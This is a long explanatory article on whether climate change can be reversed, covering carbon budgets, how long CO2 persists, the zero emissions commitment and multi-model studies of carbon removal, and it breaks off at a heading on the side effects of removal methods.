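# Can climate change be reversed? Carbon removal, solar geoengineering and the society needed to use them

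## What would it mean to reverse climate change?

Climate change is the long-term shift in temperature, rainfall, ice and sea level caused by human emissions of greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide (CO2) from coal, oil and gas. These gases slow the escape of heat to space, so the planet's surface warms until the planet again emits as much energy as it receives from the sun. Reversing climate change can mean lowering the amount of CO2 in the air, cooling the planet, or restoring reefs and coastlines lost to warming, and achieving one of these does not automatically achieve the others.

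### CO2 as a stock

Emissions are a flow, measured in tonnes per year, while the concentration of CO2 is a stock, the amount in the air at a given moment. It is measured in parts per million (ppm), the number of CO2 molecules in every million molecules of air. The stock grows in any year when people emit more than the ocean and land take up, so it can keep growing even when emissions fall. In 2026, fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4%, but the concentration will rise by about 2.2 ppm to 427.7 ppm, compared with about 278 ppm in 1750. These figures come from *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, an annual report by Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter and colleagues.

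In 2025 people emitted 42.8 billion tonnes of CO2. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* estimates that about 16 billion tonnes of that stayed in the air, the ocean absorbed about 12 billion and plants and soils about 13 billion, leaving about 2 billion unaccounted for. The split varies considerably from year to year. In 2024 the air gained about 29 billion tonnes, nearly twice as much, when El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had weakened uptake on land. Carbon Brief, in *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), expects the strong El Niño of 2026 to weaken land uptake again in 2027. A single year's change in CO2 concentration is therefore poor evidence of whether climate policy is working.

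Long-term warming from CO2 is close to proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, almost regardless of when they emitted it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of key figures from the UN's climate science panel, gives a median ratio of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. This ratio is called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), or more plainly "warming per tonne". At the present rate, humanity adds about 0.02°C a year. If it halved its emissions, the temperature would still rise, but half as fast. CO2-driven warming stops only when emissions reach about zero, give or take a small further drift called the zero emissions commitment, and it reverses only when people remove more CO2 than they emit.

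The ratio holds only for CO2. Methane breaks down in the air within a decade or so, so its warming depends more on the recent rate of emission than on the cumulative total. Official statistics often convert such gases into "CO2 equivalent" and add them to CO2, which is why emissions for the same year can be given as 42.8 billion tonnes (CO2 alone) or 58.4 billion tonnes (all the main greenhouse gases). Multiplying the larger figure, which Carbon Brief reported in *UNEP* (2026), by the warming per tonne of CO2 would give a wrong answer.

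Writers on the subject switch between units, sometimes within a page:

| Quantity | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1 gigatonne (Gt) | 1 billion tonnes |
| 1 billion tonnes of carbon | about 3.66 billion tonnes of CO2 |
| 1 ppm of CO2 in the air | about 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2 |
| 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted | about 0.45°C of warming |

One ppm of CO2 in the air amounts to 7.8 billion tonnes. Lowering the concentration by 1 ppm and keeping it there requires removing more than that, because as the concentration falls, the ocean and land release some of the CO2 they have absorbed.

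### What "reversal" can refer to

In the first sense, reversing climate change means lowering the CO2 concentration. The air now holds about 150 ppm more CO2 than it did in 1750, or roughly 1,170 billion tonnes more. People could reduce that excess considerably without cooling the planet if they also cut aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight. Forster and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases alone had warmed the planet by more than 1.6°C by 2025, but total human-caused warming was 1.37°C because other human influences, chiefly aerosols, had a net cooling effect. Losing 0.2°C of that cooling through cleaner air would cancel the effect of removing more than 400 billion tonnes of CO2.

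A second, more demanding sense of reversal is a fall in global temperature. Scientists measure global temperature as an average over the Earth's surface, relative to 1850–1900, and that average can recover while particular places do not. If the Atlantic currents that carry heat towards north-western Europe weakened during the warm decades and stayed weak, global temperature could return to its old value with Europe colder than before and other regions warmer. Scientists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system does not return along the path by which it changed. *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) executive summary reposted by Desdemona Despair, lists ocean circulation, ice sheets, permafrost carbon and corals among the systems in which further warming raises the risk of irreversible change.

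The third sense, restoring regional climates, matters most to people such as farmers and city engineers, who plan around local rain and heat rather than the global average. But even a perfect restoration of the weather would not undo all the damage. Water that ran off an ice sheet during a warm century stays in the sea long after the air above the ice has cooled, and people who left a flooded coast may have no town to return to.

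There is therefore a fourth sense, undoing the damage, which can fail even if the first succeeds completely. If people brought CO2 back to 350 ppm, roughly its level in the late 1980s, a frog species that heat and drought had wiped out in 2050 would still be extinct. So the claim that climate change is or is not reversible means little until we know which sense the speaker has in mind.

### Acting on the cause, or masking it

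Apart from adapting to warming, people can do four things about it. They can cut emissions by burning less fossil fuel and clearing less forest, which slows the buildup of CO2 in the air. They can capture CO2 at the chimney and pump it underground, which is called carbon capture and storage (CCS). They can take CO2 out of the air and store it durably, which is called carbon removal or carbon dioxide removal (CDR). Or they can leave the CO2 where it is and reflect more sunlight back to space.

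Carbon capture and carbon removal are easy to confuse because they can use the same equipment. The difference is where the carbon comes from. A coal plant that captured all its CO2 would stop adding to the amount in the air but would not reduce it. A plant that burns wood releases carbon that trees took from the air, so if it captures and buries that carbon and the forest grows back, it can leave the air with less CO2 than before. Most removal today is conventional, which works mainly through forests, soils and wood products and does not need this equipment. Novel removal includes biochar (charred plant matter), bioenergy with carbon capture, spreading crushed rock, and machines that filter CO2 from the air. These methods offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*.

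Carbon removal begins to reverse warming only when it exceeds emissions. Until then, removing a tonne slows warming as much as not emitting one. Net zero is the point at which removals balance emissions. Beyond it, emissions are net-negative and the temperature begins to fall. UNEP's plan for returning to 1.5°C, which Balkan Green Energy News described in *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years*, starts with deep cuts, then reaches net zero to make warming peak, then keeps emissions net-negative for a long period. According to Forster and colleagues, removal probably cools about as much as emission warms when the excess is small, but some model studies find that this symmetry weakens for larger reversals.

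Cutting emissions, capture and removal all act on the cause of warming. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), would mask the warming by reflecting sunlight. The leading proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It could cool the planet while CO2 kept building up in the atmosphere and the ocean kept absorbing it and becoming more acidic. Air pollution already has a similar, unintended cooling effect lower in the atmosphere. As countries cleaned up their air, the warming that pollution had masked emerged. Forster and colleagues name falling aerosol emissions as the predominant driver of the acceleration in human-caused warming since the decade 2000–2009.

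### The position in late 2026

Human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C, and Forster and colleagues estimate that it is increasing by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, it would reach about 1.4°C at the end of 2026 and 1.5°C around 2030. The 1.5°C level matters politically because governments committed in the 2015 Paris Agreement to holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

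Total CO2 emissions will reach about 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. The Global Carbon Project attributes 38.2 billion tonnes to fossil fuels and cement and 5.1 billion to changes in land use such as deforestation. This would be a record by half a billion tonnes, but the annual total is uncertain by about 3 billion. The small fall in fossil emissions is a poor guide to the long run. Carbon Brief traces it largely to the conflict in Iran and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use. Peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia raised land-use emissions.

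The carbon budget for 1.5°C, the amount of CO2 people can still emit before the world warms that much, can be worked out with simple arithmetic. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and Forster and colleagues expect pollutants other than CO2 to add a further 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for CO2. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming, so the budget is around 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. People had emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion. The published estimate, for an even chance of staying below the limit, is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, slightly less than these rounded figures give. The Global Carbon Project estimates 150 billion. The difference matters little, because success or failure in cutting methane and other non-CO2 pollutants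 could move the budget by around 200 billion tonnes either way.

On either figure, the budget lasts less than four years at current rates. Health Policy Watch reported that UNEP could find only one path that stays within it, in which global CO2 emissions fall steadily from 2025 and reach zero by 2031. This is consistent with the budget, since a straight-line fall from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero over six years adds up to 126 billion tonnes. No government is planning for such a fall. UNEP therefore called a larger breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable" in its October 2026 Emissions Gap Report, the yearly comparison of what countries promise with what their goals require. The report then covers overshoot, which means passing a temperature limit temporarily and later returning below it.

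In the lowest-overshoot scenario that UNEP still considers possible, warming has a 66% chance of peaking at no more than 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century, and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This scenario requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while countries' new pledges, if fully delivered, would cut them by 11–15%. It also requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 over the century, more than seven years of present emissions. UNEP acknowledges, in the summary that Desdemona Despair reposted, that the ability to remove so much is uncertain. Every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to the peak. The scenario assumes stringent action from 2025, but CO2 emissions have risen since then, so the lowest achievable peak is probably a little higher already.

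UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026). An earlier UNEP report, from September, projected 2.6°C under current policies (Fortune, 2026), so the 2.6°C figure can refer to either scenario. Warming could continue after 2100, because CO2 keeps adding to it as long as net CO2 emissions stay above zero.

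### Why the length of the damage matters

The American broadcaster PBS reported that even on the better paths, the world will probably spend "many, many decades" above 1.5°C. Some of the harm will end when the planet cools. A run of failed harvests is a disaster for the people who live through it, but their grandchildren may farm the same land. Other harm lasts longer. A sea that keeps rising for five centuries harms about twenty generations, and the extinction of a species is permanent.

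For anyone who gives future people the same weight as the living, a constant yearly loss that lasts 5,000 years is a hundred times as large as one that lasts 50. The difference is much smaller for someone who discounts the future steeply. Duration matters most in judging whether climate change could be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. By that standard, very bad warming that people reverse within two centuries is a different kind of event from warming that nobody ever reverses, even if the two look identical to people alive in 2100. The outcome depends partly on physics and partly on whether there are people with the means and organisation to do the work for as long as it takes.

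## How long does warming last if no carbon is removed?

If people stopped emitting CO2 and never removed any from the air, the planet would stay near its peak temperature for at least a thousand years. Part of the extra CO2 would remain in the air for more than a hundred thousand years. Natural processes remove CO2, but the fast ones can take up only a limited amount, and the ones that remove the rest are extremely slow.

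### Where the carbon goes

Methane breaks down in the air, but CO2 only moves between the air, the ocean, plants, soils and rock. To track this movement, scientists model a pulse, a large amount of CO2 that enters the air all at once.

In the first years and decades, plants and the surface ocean take up the most CO2. Extra CO2 speeds up photosynthesis, so forests and soils gain carbon until a shortage of nitrogen or phosphorus limits growth and decay catches up. In seawater, CO2 reacts with dissolved carbonate to form bicarbonate, which keeps the carbon in solution. This uses up carbonate, so water that has already absorbed a lot of CO2 takes up a smaller share of any that is added later. Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, compared how fifteen models responded to a pulse of CO2 and found that land and ocean each took up about a fifth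 of it within 20 years.

After that, the pace depends on how quickly surface water sinks and carries its carbon down. Water sinks mainly in the North Atlantic and around Antarctica, and does not return to the surface for centuries or longer. *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) estimates that the air and the ocean need about 250 years to approach balance after a release of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and about 450 years after a release of 5,000 billion. At that point, 20–35% of the released CO2 is still in the air, and it would stay there for ever if carbon moved only between air and seawater.

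The acidified water slowly dissolves calcium carbonate, the material of seashells and limestone, on the sea floor and on land. This restores some of the ocean's capacity to absorb CO2, so the ocean takes more CO2 from the air over 3,000 to 7,000 years. Only part of the calcium carbonate on the sea floor can dissolve, because the clay left behind as shells dissolve gradually covers the rest. A release of 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon would use up nearly all of the part that can dissolve.

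The last sink is the weathering of silicate rocks such as basalt and granite. CO2 reacts with calcium in the rock and ends up as carbonate sediment on the sea floor, which returns the carbon to the solid earth. The reaction runs faster in a warm, wet climate, so it acts as a thermostat, but it takes hundreds of thousands of years to work. The geological record supports this timescale. About 55 million years ago, during the Paleocene-Eocene thermal maximum, a large, abrupt release of carbon warmed the planet, and the recovery took perhaps 150,000 years.

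### How much is left, and when

Joos and colleagues fitted a formula to the average of their models, which scientists call an impulse-response function. It gives the share of a pulse, *f*, that is still in the air after *t* years:

*f*(*t*) = 0.217 + 0.224 e^(−*t*/394) + 0.282 e^(−*t*/36.5) + 0.276 e^(−*t*/4.3)

The three exponential terms shrink towards zero at different rates. After 100 years, the term with the 4.3-year timescale is almost zero, the 36.5-year term is 0.018 and the 394-year term is 0.174. Adding the constant 0.217 gives 0.41, which means 41% of the pulse is left. After 1,000 years the formula gives 24%, while the models themselves average 25%, with an uncertainty of 9 percentage points either way.

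According to the formula, about 17.5 billion of the 42.8 billion tonnes of CO2 that people emitted in 2025 will still be in the air in 2125, and about 10 billion in 3025. These figures are approximate because the researchers fitted the formula to a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon (about 366 billion tonnes of CO2) released into air with 389 ppm of CO2. A larger share stays in the air if the pulse is larger or the air already contains more CO2.

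The fit has a constant term of 0.217 because it ends at 1,000 years, before reactions with carbonate and silicate rock have removed much CO2. Those reactions later lower the share of the released CO2 still in the air to roughly 10–15% after 10,000 years for a moderate release.

Many people have heard a much shorter figure, such as 100 years. Archer and colleagues trace the confusion to two meanings of "lifetime". The first is how long a given CO2 molecule stays in the air. This may be only a few years, but when the ocean or land absorbs a molecule, it usually releases another, which leaves the concentration unchanged. The second is how long the concentration takes to recover, which is what matters for the climate. The UN's climate science panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), added to the confusion in 1990, when a table in a summary for policymakers listed an atmospheric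 lifetime of 50 to 200 years. That was the time CO2 needs to come into balance with the ocean, and it ignored the CO2 that remains in the air afterwards. Later editions lowered the bottom of the range to five years, and the IPCC dropped the table in 2007.

### Why the temperature stays level

Most of the warming from a pulse of CO2 remains after a century, even though 59% of the CO2 has left the air, because the ocean is still warming when emissions stop. The ocean has taken up about 91% of the extra heat the planet has retained since 1971. This uptake keeps the surface cooler than the CO2 in the air would eventually make it. Once emissions stop, the falling CO2 level cools the surface, but the ocean also takes up less and less heat, which warms the surface.

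If all the CO2 in Joos and colleagues' pulse experiment stayed in the air, it would eventually warm the planet by 0.49°C. In the first 20 years, the surface warms by only 0.20°C. By year 100, so much CO2 has left the air that the rest can sustain only about 0.21°C of warming, close to the warming already reached, and the surface cools slowly from then on. After 1,000 years, three-quarters of the CO2 has left the air, but the warming has fallen by only 30%, to 0.14°C.

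*Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects in ten climate models from a joint experiment called flat10MIP. Fifty years after emissions stop, continued ocean warming adds 0.22°C and CO2 uptake subtracts 0.23°C.

Researchers disagree about how surprising this near-perfect match is. Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, attribute it to mixing with the deep ocean, which governs the uptake of both heat and carbon. Sanderson and colleagues call it a physical coincidence that the two rates are comparable. If they are right, there is less reason to expect the match to hold in a much hotter world. Early results from Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, suggest that it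 may not. In their models, temperatures stay nearly level after emissions stop if warming has reached no more than about 2°C, but above that most of the models keep warming.

The common statement that there is more "warming in the pipeline" is consistent with this. It usually refers to the warming that would follow if the CO2 *concentration* stayed constant, which would require people to keep emitting enough to replace what the sinks take up. At zero emissions the concentration falls, and most of that warming never reaches the surface. Sanderson and colleagues found that a change in ocean behaviour large enough to add 0.5°C of warming at constant concentration would add only about 0.05°C in the 50 years after emissions stop.

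### The zero emissions commitment

The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) is the change in global temperature after net CO2 emissions reach zero. A positive value means further warming and a negative value means cooling. Scientists usually report the change at 50 years after emissions reach net zero.

In its sixth assessment, the IPCC gave a central estimate of zero for the change in temperature after carbon emissions stop. It judged that the change was more than 66% likely to be smaller than 0.3°C in either direction. These figures assume that people have emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and warmed the planet by about 2°C, so 0.3°C is 15% of that warming. Palazzo Corner, Siegert and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* that this leaves up to a one-in-three chance of a larger change, and that the IPCC had low confidence even in whether the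 change would be warming or cooling.

The spread between models is consistent with this. In the largest comparison, with 18 models, the temperature change 50 years after emissions stopped ranged from −0.36°C to +0.29°C. With twice the total emissions, the upper end rose to +0.52°C.

The main reason to think the true value could be above the models' average is that many models leave out thawing permafrost and peat, which release carbon as they warm. Palazzo Corner and colleagues think permafrost could add about 1% to the warming over decades but more than 10% over millennia. Low clouds may also reflect less sunlight as the pattern of sea-surface temperatures shifts, but nobody knows how that pattern will develop once emissions reach zero. In some long simulations, the planet cools for a century and then starts to warm again.

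Forests spreading northwards, however, could absorb about as much carbon as permafrost loses, although both amounts are highly uncertain. Eight of the ten models that Sanderson and colleagues examined cool slightly after emissions stop. On this evidence, no change in temperature is a reasonable central estimate for the first 50 years after emissions stop, but it is a weak basis for statements about the year 2500.

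The uncertainty is large compared with the amounts of carbon discussed in climate policy. If warming peaked at 1.5°C and then rose by another 15%, or about 0.2°C, reversing that rise would require removing roughly 500 billion tonnes of CO2, based on the usual estimate of warming per tonne. That is more than the 320 billion tonnes removed over the century in UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario.

All these figures concern CO2 alone. Net zero in the Paris Agreement covers all greenhouse gases, and the outlook under that target is somewhat better because the warming from methane fades. Nathaniel Tarshish of Harvard and co-authors estimate that reaching and keeping the target would lower the global temperature by at least 0.6°C over the following centuries, according to the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026). But the target requires removals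 to balance remaining emissions for centuries, so the estimate does not apply to a world that removes nothing.

### Local climates keep changing

King, Ziehn and colleagues (2024) studied what happens in particular places while the global average temperature stays level. In *Exploring climate stabilisation at different global warming levels in ACCESS-ESM-1.5*, they used ACCESS-ESM-1.5, an Australian climate model, to run seven simulations of 1,000 years each. In each simulation, CO2 emissions fall to zero at a different point in this century, with no further interference after that.

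In these runs, the Southern Ocean keeps warming and Antarctic sea ice keeps shrinking for many centuries, while rainfall trends change in many regions. In the Arctic, late-summer ice almost disappears if emissions continue until 2060, and it does not come back. El Niño events become weaker and less frequent than they are while the planet is warming. The regional changes are larger in the hotter simulations, so delaying net zero by a few decades affects regional climates for centuries. *Detectability of Post‐Net Zero Climate Changes and the Effects of Delay* (King, 2025), a follow-up analysis, found that within a few centuries many places in the southern hemisphere had warmed detectably and many in the northern hemisphere had cooled. Someone planning a reservoir or a port therefore could not assume that the climate would stop changing at net zero.

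A study also found no meaningful decline in heatwaves over the 1,000 years after net zero, according to SciTechDaily's *Delaying net zero could lock the planet into 1000 years*. If net zero comes in 2050 or later, countries near the equator can expect a heatwave that would break today's records at least once a year.

The ACCESS-ESM-1.5 results come from a single model, and some may not hold in others. Few modelling centres have run anything comparable, because a full climate model takes a lot of computing time and most net-zero experiments stop after 300 years. In *Extended net zero simulations are critical for informed decision making*, King, Abram and colleagues (2025) ask other centres to extend two of their planned runs to 1,000 years. Until they do, the direction of the Southern Ocean's warming is better supported than, say, a forecast of Australian drought in 2700.

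### From 1,000 to 10,000 years

Long-run warming depends mostly on total emissions. Archer and colleagues compared a moderate release with one from burning most of the fossil carbon in the ground. The shares in the table are theirs. The concentrations and temperatures are calculated from those shares, assuming that a doubling of CO2 eventually warms the planet by 3°C, a mid-range value.

| | Moderate total | Very large total |
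|---|---|---|
| CO2 emitted | 3,660 billion tonnes | 18,300 billion tonnes |
| Share in the air once the ocean has caught up | about 20% | about 35% |
| CO2 concentration then | about 370 ppm | about 1,100 ppm |
| Warming this would sustain | about 1.3°C | about 6°C |

Five times the emissions leave almost nine times as much extra CO2, because the ocean absorbs a smaller share of a large release. By year 10,000, reactions with carbonate and silicate rock would have reduced the warming in the moderate case to between 0.7 and 1°C. In the very large case, the planet would stay several degrees hotter for thousands of years.

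People had emitted about 2,600 billion tonnes by the early 2020s, according to *Earth system responses to different levels of greenhouse gas emissions mitigation* (2024). At present rates, the total will pass the moderate figure in the late 2040s. In a middle scenario from the same review, warming reaches 2.7°C in 2100, close to UNEP's projection for current policies. By 2300, total emissions in that scenario reach about 6,100 billion tonnes and warming reaches 3.3°C, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6°C. The very large total resembles the one in the review's highest scenario, which would require a worldwide return to coal that the review describes as unlikely.

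### What "irreversible" meant in 2009

Keeling and Bacastow predicted in 1977 that the CO2 concentration would take at least 10,000 years to return to its old level. But the claim that climate change is irreversible comes in its present form largely from the papers by Archer's and Solomon's groups, which appeared two days apart in January 2009. Archer and colleagues showed how long part of the added CO2 stays in the atmosphere. They objected to the popular belief that global warming would be over in a century or so, which they blamed on calculations that left out this long-lasting part.

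Solomon and colleagues dealt with the warming itself. They let emissions in a model grow by 2% a year until CO2 peaked at levels between 450 and 1,200 ppm, then cut them to zero. In every case the temperature stayed within about half a degree of where it was until the year 3000, and about 40% of the peak rise in CO2 was still there. (This is compatible with the 20% in the table. About half of all emissions are in the air at the peak and a fifth at the end, and a fifth is 40% of a half.)

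They also calculated that after a peak of 450 ppm, dry seasons in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia would have 8–10% less rain for as long as the warming lasted. That is close to the shortfall during the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, which ended after a decade or two. At 2026's rate of increase, carbon dioxide will reach 450 ppm in about ten years.

Solomon and colleagues defined "irreversible" as lasting beyond the year 3000. They excluded "geo-engineering measures that might be able to remove gases already in the atmosphere", along with any attempt to cool the planet directly. They also called a sudden end to emissions the upper bound on how much reversal is possible. That bound applies only if people stop emitting and then do nothing else, which is easy to miss when it is quoted alone. Neither paper tested what would happen if people removed CO2 from the atmosphere.

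## Does removing carbon bring the temperature back down?

In climate simulations, removing CO2 lowers the temperature roughly in proportion to the amount removed. The amounts are very large, though, and a tonne removed may not cool the planet by exactly as much as a tonne emitted warmed it.

### Tonnes per degree

The simplest estimate assumes that the ratio for emissions, 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, also works in reverse. Cooling the planet by 0.1°C then takes 0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 billion, or about 220 billion tonnes. UNEP uses the same figure and equates it to five years of global emissions, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. Removing it would take far longer than emitting it did:

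| Cooling | Net removal needed | Time at 5 billion tonnes a year | Time at 10 billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 220 billion tonnes | 44 years | 22 years |
| 0.3°C (from 1.8°C to 1.5°C) | 670 billion tonnes | 130 years | 67 years |
| 0.5°C | 1,100 billion tonnes | 220 years | 110 years |
| 1.3°C (from 2.8°C to 1.5°C) | 2,900 billion tonnes | 580 years | 290 years |

The last row starts from the warming that UNEP projects for 2100 under current policies.

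These are net amounts, so a world that removes 10 billion tonnes a year and emits 6 billion cools only as fast as one that removes 4 billion and emits nothing. People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. In the most ambitious scenarios in the 2026 edition of State of CDR, an assessment of carbon removal worldwide, that rises to 8.8 billion by 2050, with a range of 6.5 to 13.3 billion, before subtracting remaining emissions. The New Republic's *Carbon Capture Won't Save Us Anytime Soon* quotes UNEP's estimate that forestry at its current scale would need more than a century to undo 0.1°C of warming, even with no remaining emissions.

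UNEP warned in September 2026 that returning to 1.5°C this century becomes increasingly difficult if warming peaks above 1.8°C, according to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*. Cooling the planet by 0.3°C between 2050 and 2100 through carbon removal alone would take a net 13 billion tonnes of removal a year. Argus Media reported that UNEP considers removal unlikely to lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century, even with optimistic growth.

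Carbon removal supplies only part of the cooling in UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario. Removing the scenario's 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would lower the temperature by at most 0.14°C, and by less if some of the removal only offsets remaining emissions. The rest of the fall to 1.5°C has to come from other changes, such as a decline in methane.

The ratio is also uncertain. The IPCC's likely range is equivalent to 0.27–0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, so undoing 0.1°C of warming could take 160 to 370 billion tonnes. If the true ratio is high, each tonne removed cools the planet more, but past emissions will also have caused more warming to undo.

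### Why the way down can differ from the way up

As people remove CO2 from the air, the ocean and land release some back into it. If people could remove 220 billion tonnes at once, the concentration would drop by 28 ppm. CO2 would then escape from surface seawater, and plants would grow more slowly and take up less. If these processes offset a removal at the same rate as the ocean and land absorb added CO2 in Joos and colleagues' formula, about 41% of the drop, or 12 ppm, would remain after a century.

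This alone does not make removal less effective than the table suggests, because the ratio of 0.45°C already reflects the matching uptake by the ocean and land after people emit CO2. Removal falls short of the table's figures only if the ocean and land release more CO2 than they absorbed, or if the temperature responds slowly.

In *Asymmetry in the climate–carbon cycle response to positive and negative CO2 emissions* (2021), Kirsten Zickfeld, of Simon Fraser University in Canada, and colleagues found signs of the first problem. In their model, emitting a pulse of CO2 raised the atmospheric concentration more than removing an equal pulse lowered it.

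Chimuka and Zickfeld (2026), in *Asymmetry in carbon cycle feedbacks and transient climate response*, looked for the causes. They held the CO2 concentration in a model at 560 ppm, twice its pre-industrial level, for 6,000 simulated years so that the climate could settle. They then raised it by 280 ppm in one run and lowered it by 280 ppm in another. Raising it took emissions of about 2,900 billion tonnes of CO2, while lowering it took removals of about 3,600 billion. Land explains about half of the difference, because it gained 260 billion tonnes of CO2 in the first run and lost 560 billion in the second. Plants respond less to extra CO2 as the concentration rises, so their growth slows more when CO2 falls from 560 ppm than it speeds up when CO2 rises from there. The ocean also lost more carbon in the second run than it gained in the first.

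Even so, removal cooled the model by 0.44°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, while emission warmed it by only 0.37°C. The warming effect of CO2 depends on the proportional change in its concentration, so a fall from 560 to 280 ppm, which halves it, has a larger effect than a rise from 560 to 840 ppm, which increases it by only 50%. Chimuka and Zickfeld then compared that kind of fall with a rise over the same range, from 280 to 560 ppm. The gap shrank and changed direction, with removal cooling the model less than emission warmed it.

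Real removal would also begin while the ocean was still responding to past emissions, so Chimuka and Zickfeld expect it to cool the planet less per tonne in practice. Their model's simplified atmosphere leaves out changes in clouds, so the results are a better guide to the direction of this effect than to its size.

Returning CO2 to its present level would not immediately return the temperature to its present level, because the ocean stores heat during the warm decades and keeps the surface from cooling quickly. *Observationally constrained global warming hysteresis under CO2 removal* uses a simple model fitted to temperature records to estimate that the planet will be 0.7°C warmer (95% range 0.5–1.0°C) at a given CO2 concentration when CO2 is falling than when it was rising.

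Comparing temperatures at the same net total of emissions gives a different result. If people emit 500 billion tonnes beyond some point and then remove all of it, the air ends up with less CO2 than it held at that point, because the ocean has had extra decades to absorb it. The lower concentration offsets some or all of the effect of the stored heat. The same near-balance keeps the temperature level after net zero.

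### What ten climate models found

To find out how well the two effects cancel, Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, gave ten climate models identical emissions. Earlier reversal experiments had prescribed the CO2 concentration instead, so the emissions differed from model to model. Switching from a rising to a falling concentration also implied a sudden drop in emissions of about 180 billion tonnes a year, more than four times what people now emit. The flat10MIP project replaced this with three smoother experiments:

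- **Constant emissions.** People emit 36.6 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, slightly less than today, for 150 years. The total reaches 3,660 billion tonnes in year 100.
- **Zero emissions.** Emissions stop abruptly in year 100, and the simulation continues for another 220 years.
- **Removal.** From year 100, emissions fall steadily. They reach net zero in year 150 and a net removal of 36.6 billion tonnes a year in year 200. Removal continues at that rate until year 300, when people have taken out everything they emitted.

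In the removal experiment, cumulative emissions peak at about 4,600 billion tonnes in year 150. They are 3,660 billion tonnes in year 100 and again in year 200, after people have removed the excess. If temperature depended only on cumulative emissions, it would be the same in both years. The third column of the table gives the difference, with a plus sign if the planet was warmer in year 200.

| Model | Warming in year 100 | Difference in year 200 | When warming peaked |
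|---|---|---|---|
| UKESM (UK) | 2.50°C | +0.48°C | 1 year before net zero |
| ACCESS (Australia) | 1.75°C | +0.23°C | 7 years after |
| UVic (Canada) | 1.80°C | +0.20°C | 3 years after |
| CESM2 (US) | 1.95°C | +0.03°C | 10 years before |
| CNRM (France) | 1.72°C | +0.03°C | 10 years before |
| GISS (US) | 1.62°C | +0.01°C | 4 years before |
| HadCM3 (UK) | 1.53°C | −0.06°C | 6 years after |
| NorESM (Norway) | 1.18°C | −0.23°C | 33 years before |
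| MPI (Germany) | 1.50°C | −0.24°C | 1 year after |
| GFDL (US) | 1.45°C | −0.25°C | 29 years before |

The differences average only 0.02°C, so these models give no reason to expect that removing carbon affects temperature systematically less than emitting it. But only four of the ten return to within 0.1°C of their earlier temperature. UKESM ends 0.48°C warmer, and undoing that would require removing about another 700 billion tonnes, based on that model's ratio of warming to emissions. GFDL ends cooler than its earlier temperature, so removal could have stopped roughly 600 billion tonnes sooner. Sanderson and colleagues put the spread at about 10% of the expected warming in either direction throughout the removal phase.

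Chimuka and Zickfeld used the UVic model, one of the three that are more than 0.1°C warmer on the way down, so their expectation that removal will be less effective may partly reflect their choice of model. The ten-model comparison is better evidence on this point, and it supports using the same ratio in both directions as a central estimate.

The models that keep warming after emissions stop are mostly the same ones that stay warmer after removal. So the zero emissions commitment explains much of the asymmetry, although it doesn't account for the whole gap in GFDL and UKESM. Most of the uncertainty about global temperature would therefore exist even if people never overshot and emitted only the smaller total before stopping.

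By the end of the experiment, people have removed every tonne of CO2 they emitted. The global temperature is then between 0.7°C below and 0.5°C above its pre-industrial level, depending on the model. The ocean still holds 440–810 billion tonnes of the added CO2, and the land holds about as much carbon as it did at the start, or slightly less. Since human emissions and removals now cancel out, the air must hold between 30 and 100 ppm less CO2 than it did before people began emitting. The average temperature can therefore return to its pre-industrial level while the ocean remains warmer and the air holds less CO2 than before.

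In some models, the cooling per tonne removed also changes partway through the removal phase. Sanderson and colleagues suspect shifts in ocean circulation but have not yet established the cause. Each full model ran each experiment only once, so chance variation in the weather accounts for some of the differences. The simulations remove carbon at about 17 times today's rate and include no greenhouse gas other than CO2.

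### Side effects of the removal methods

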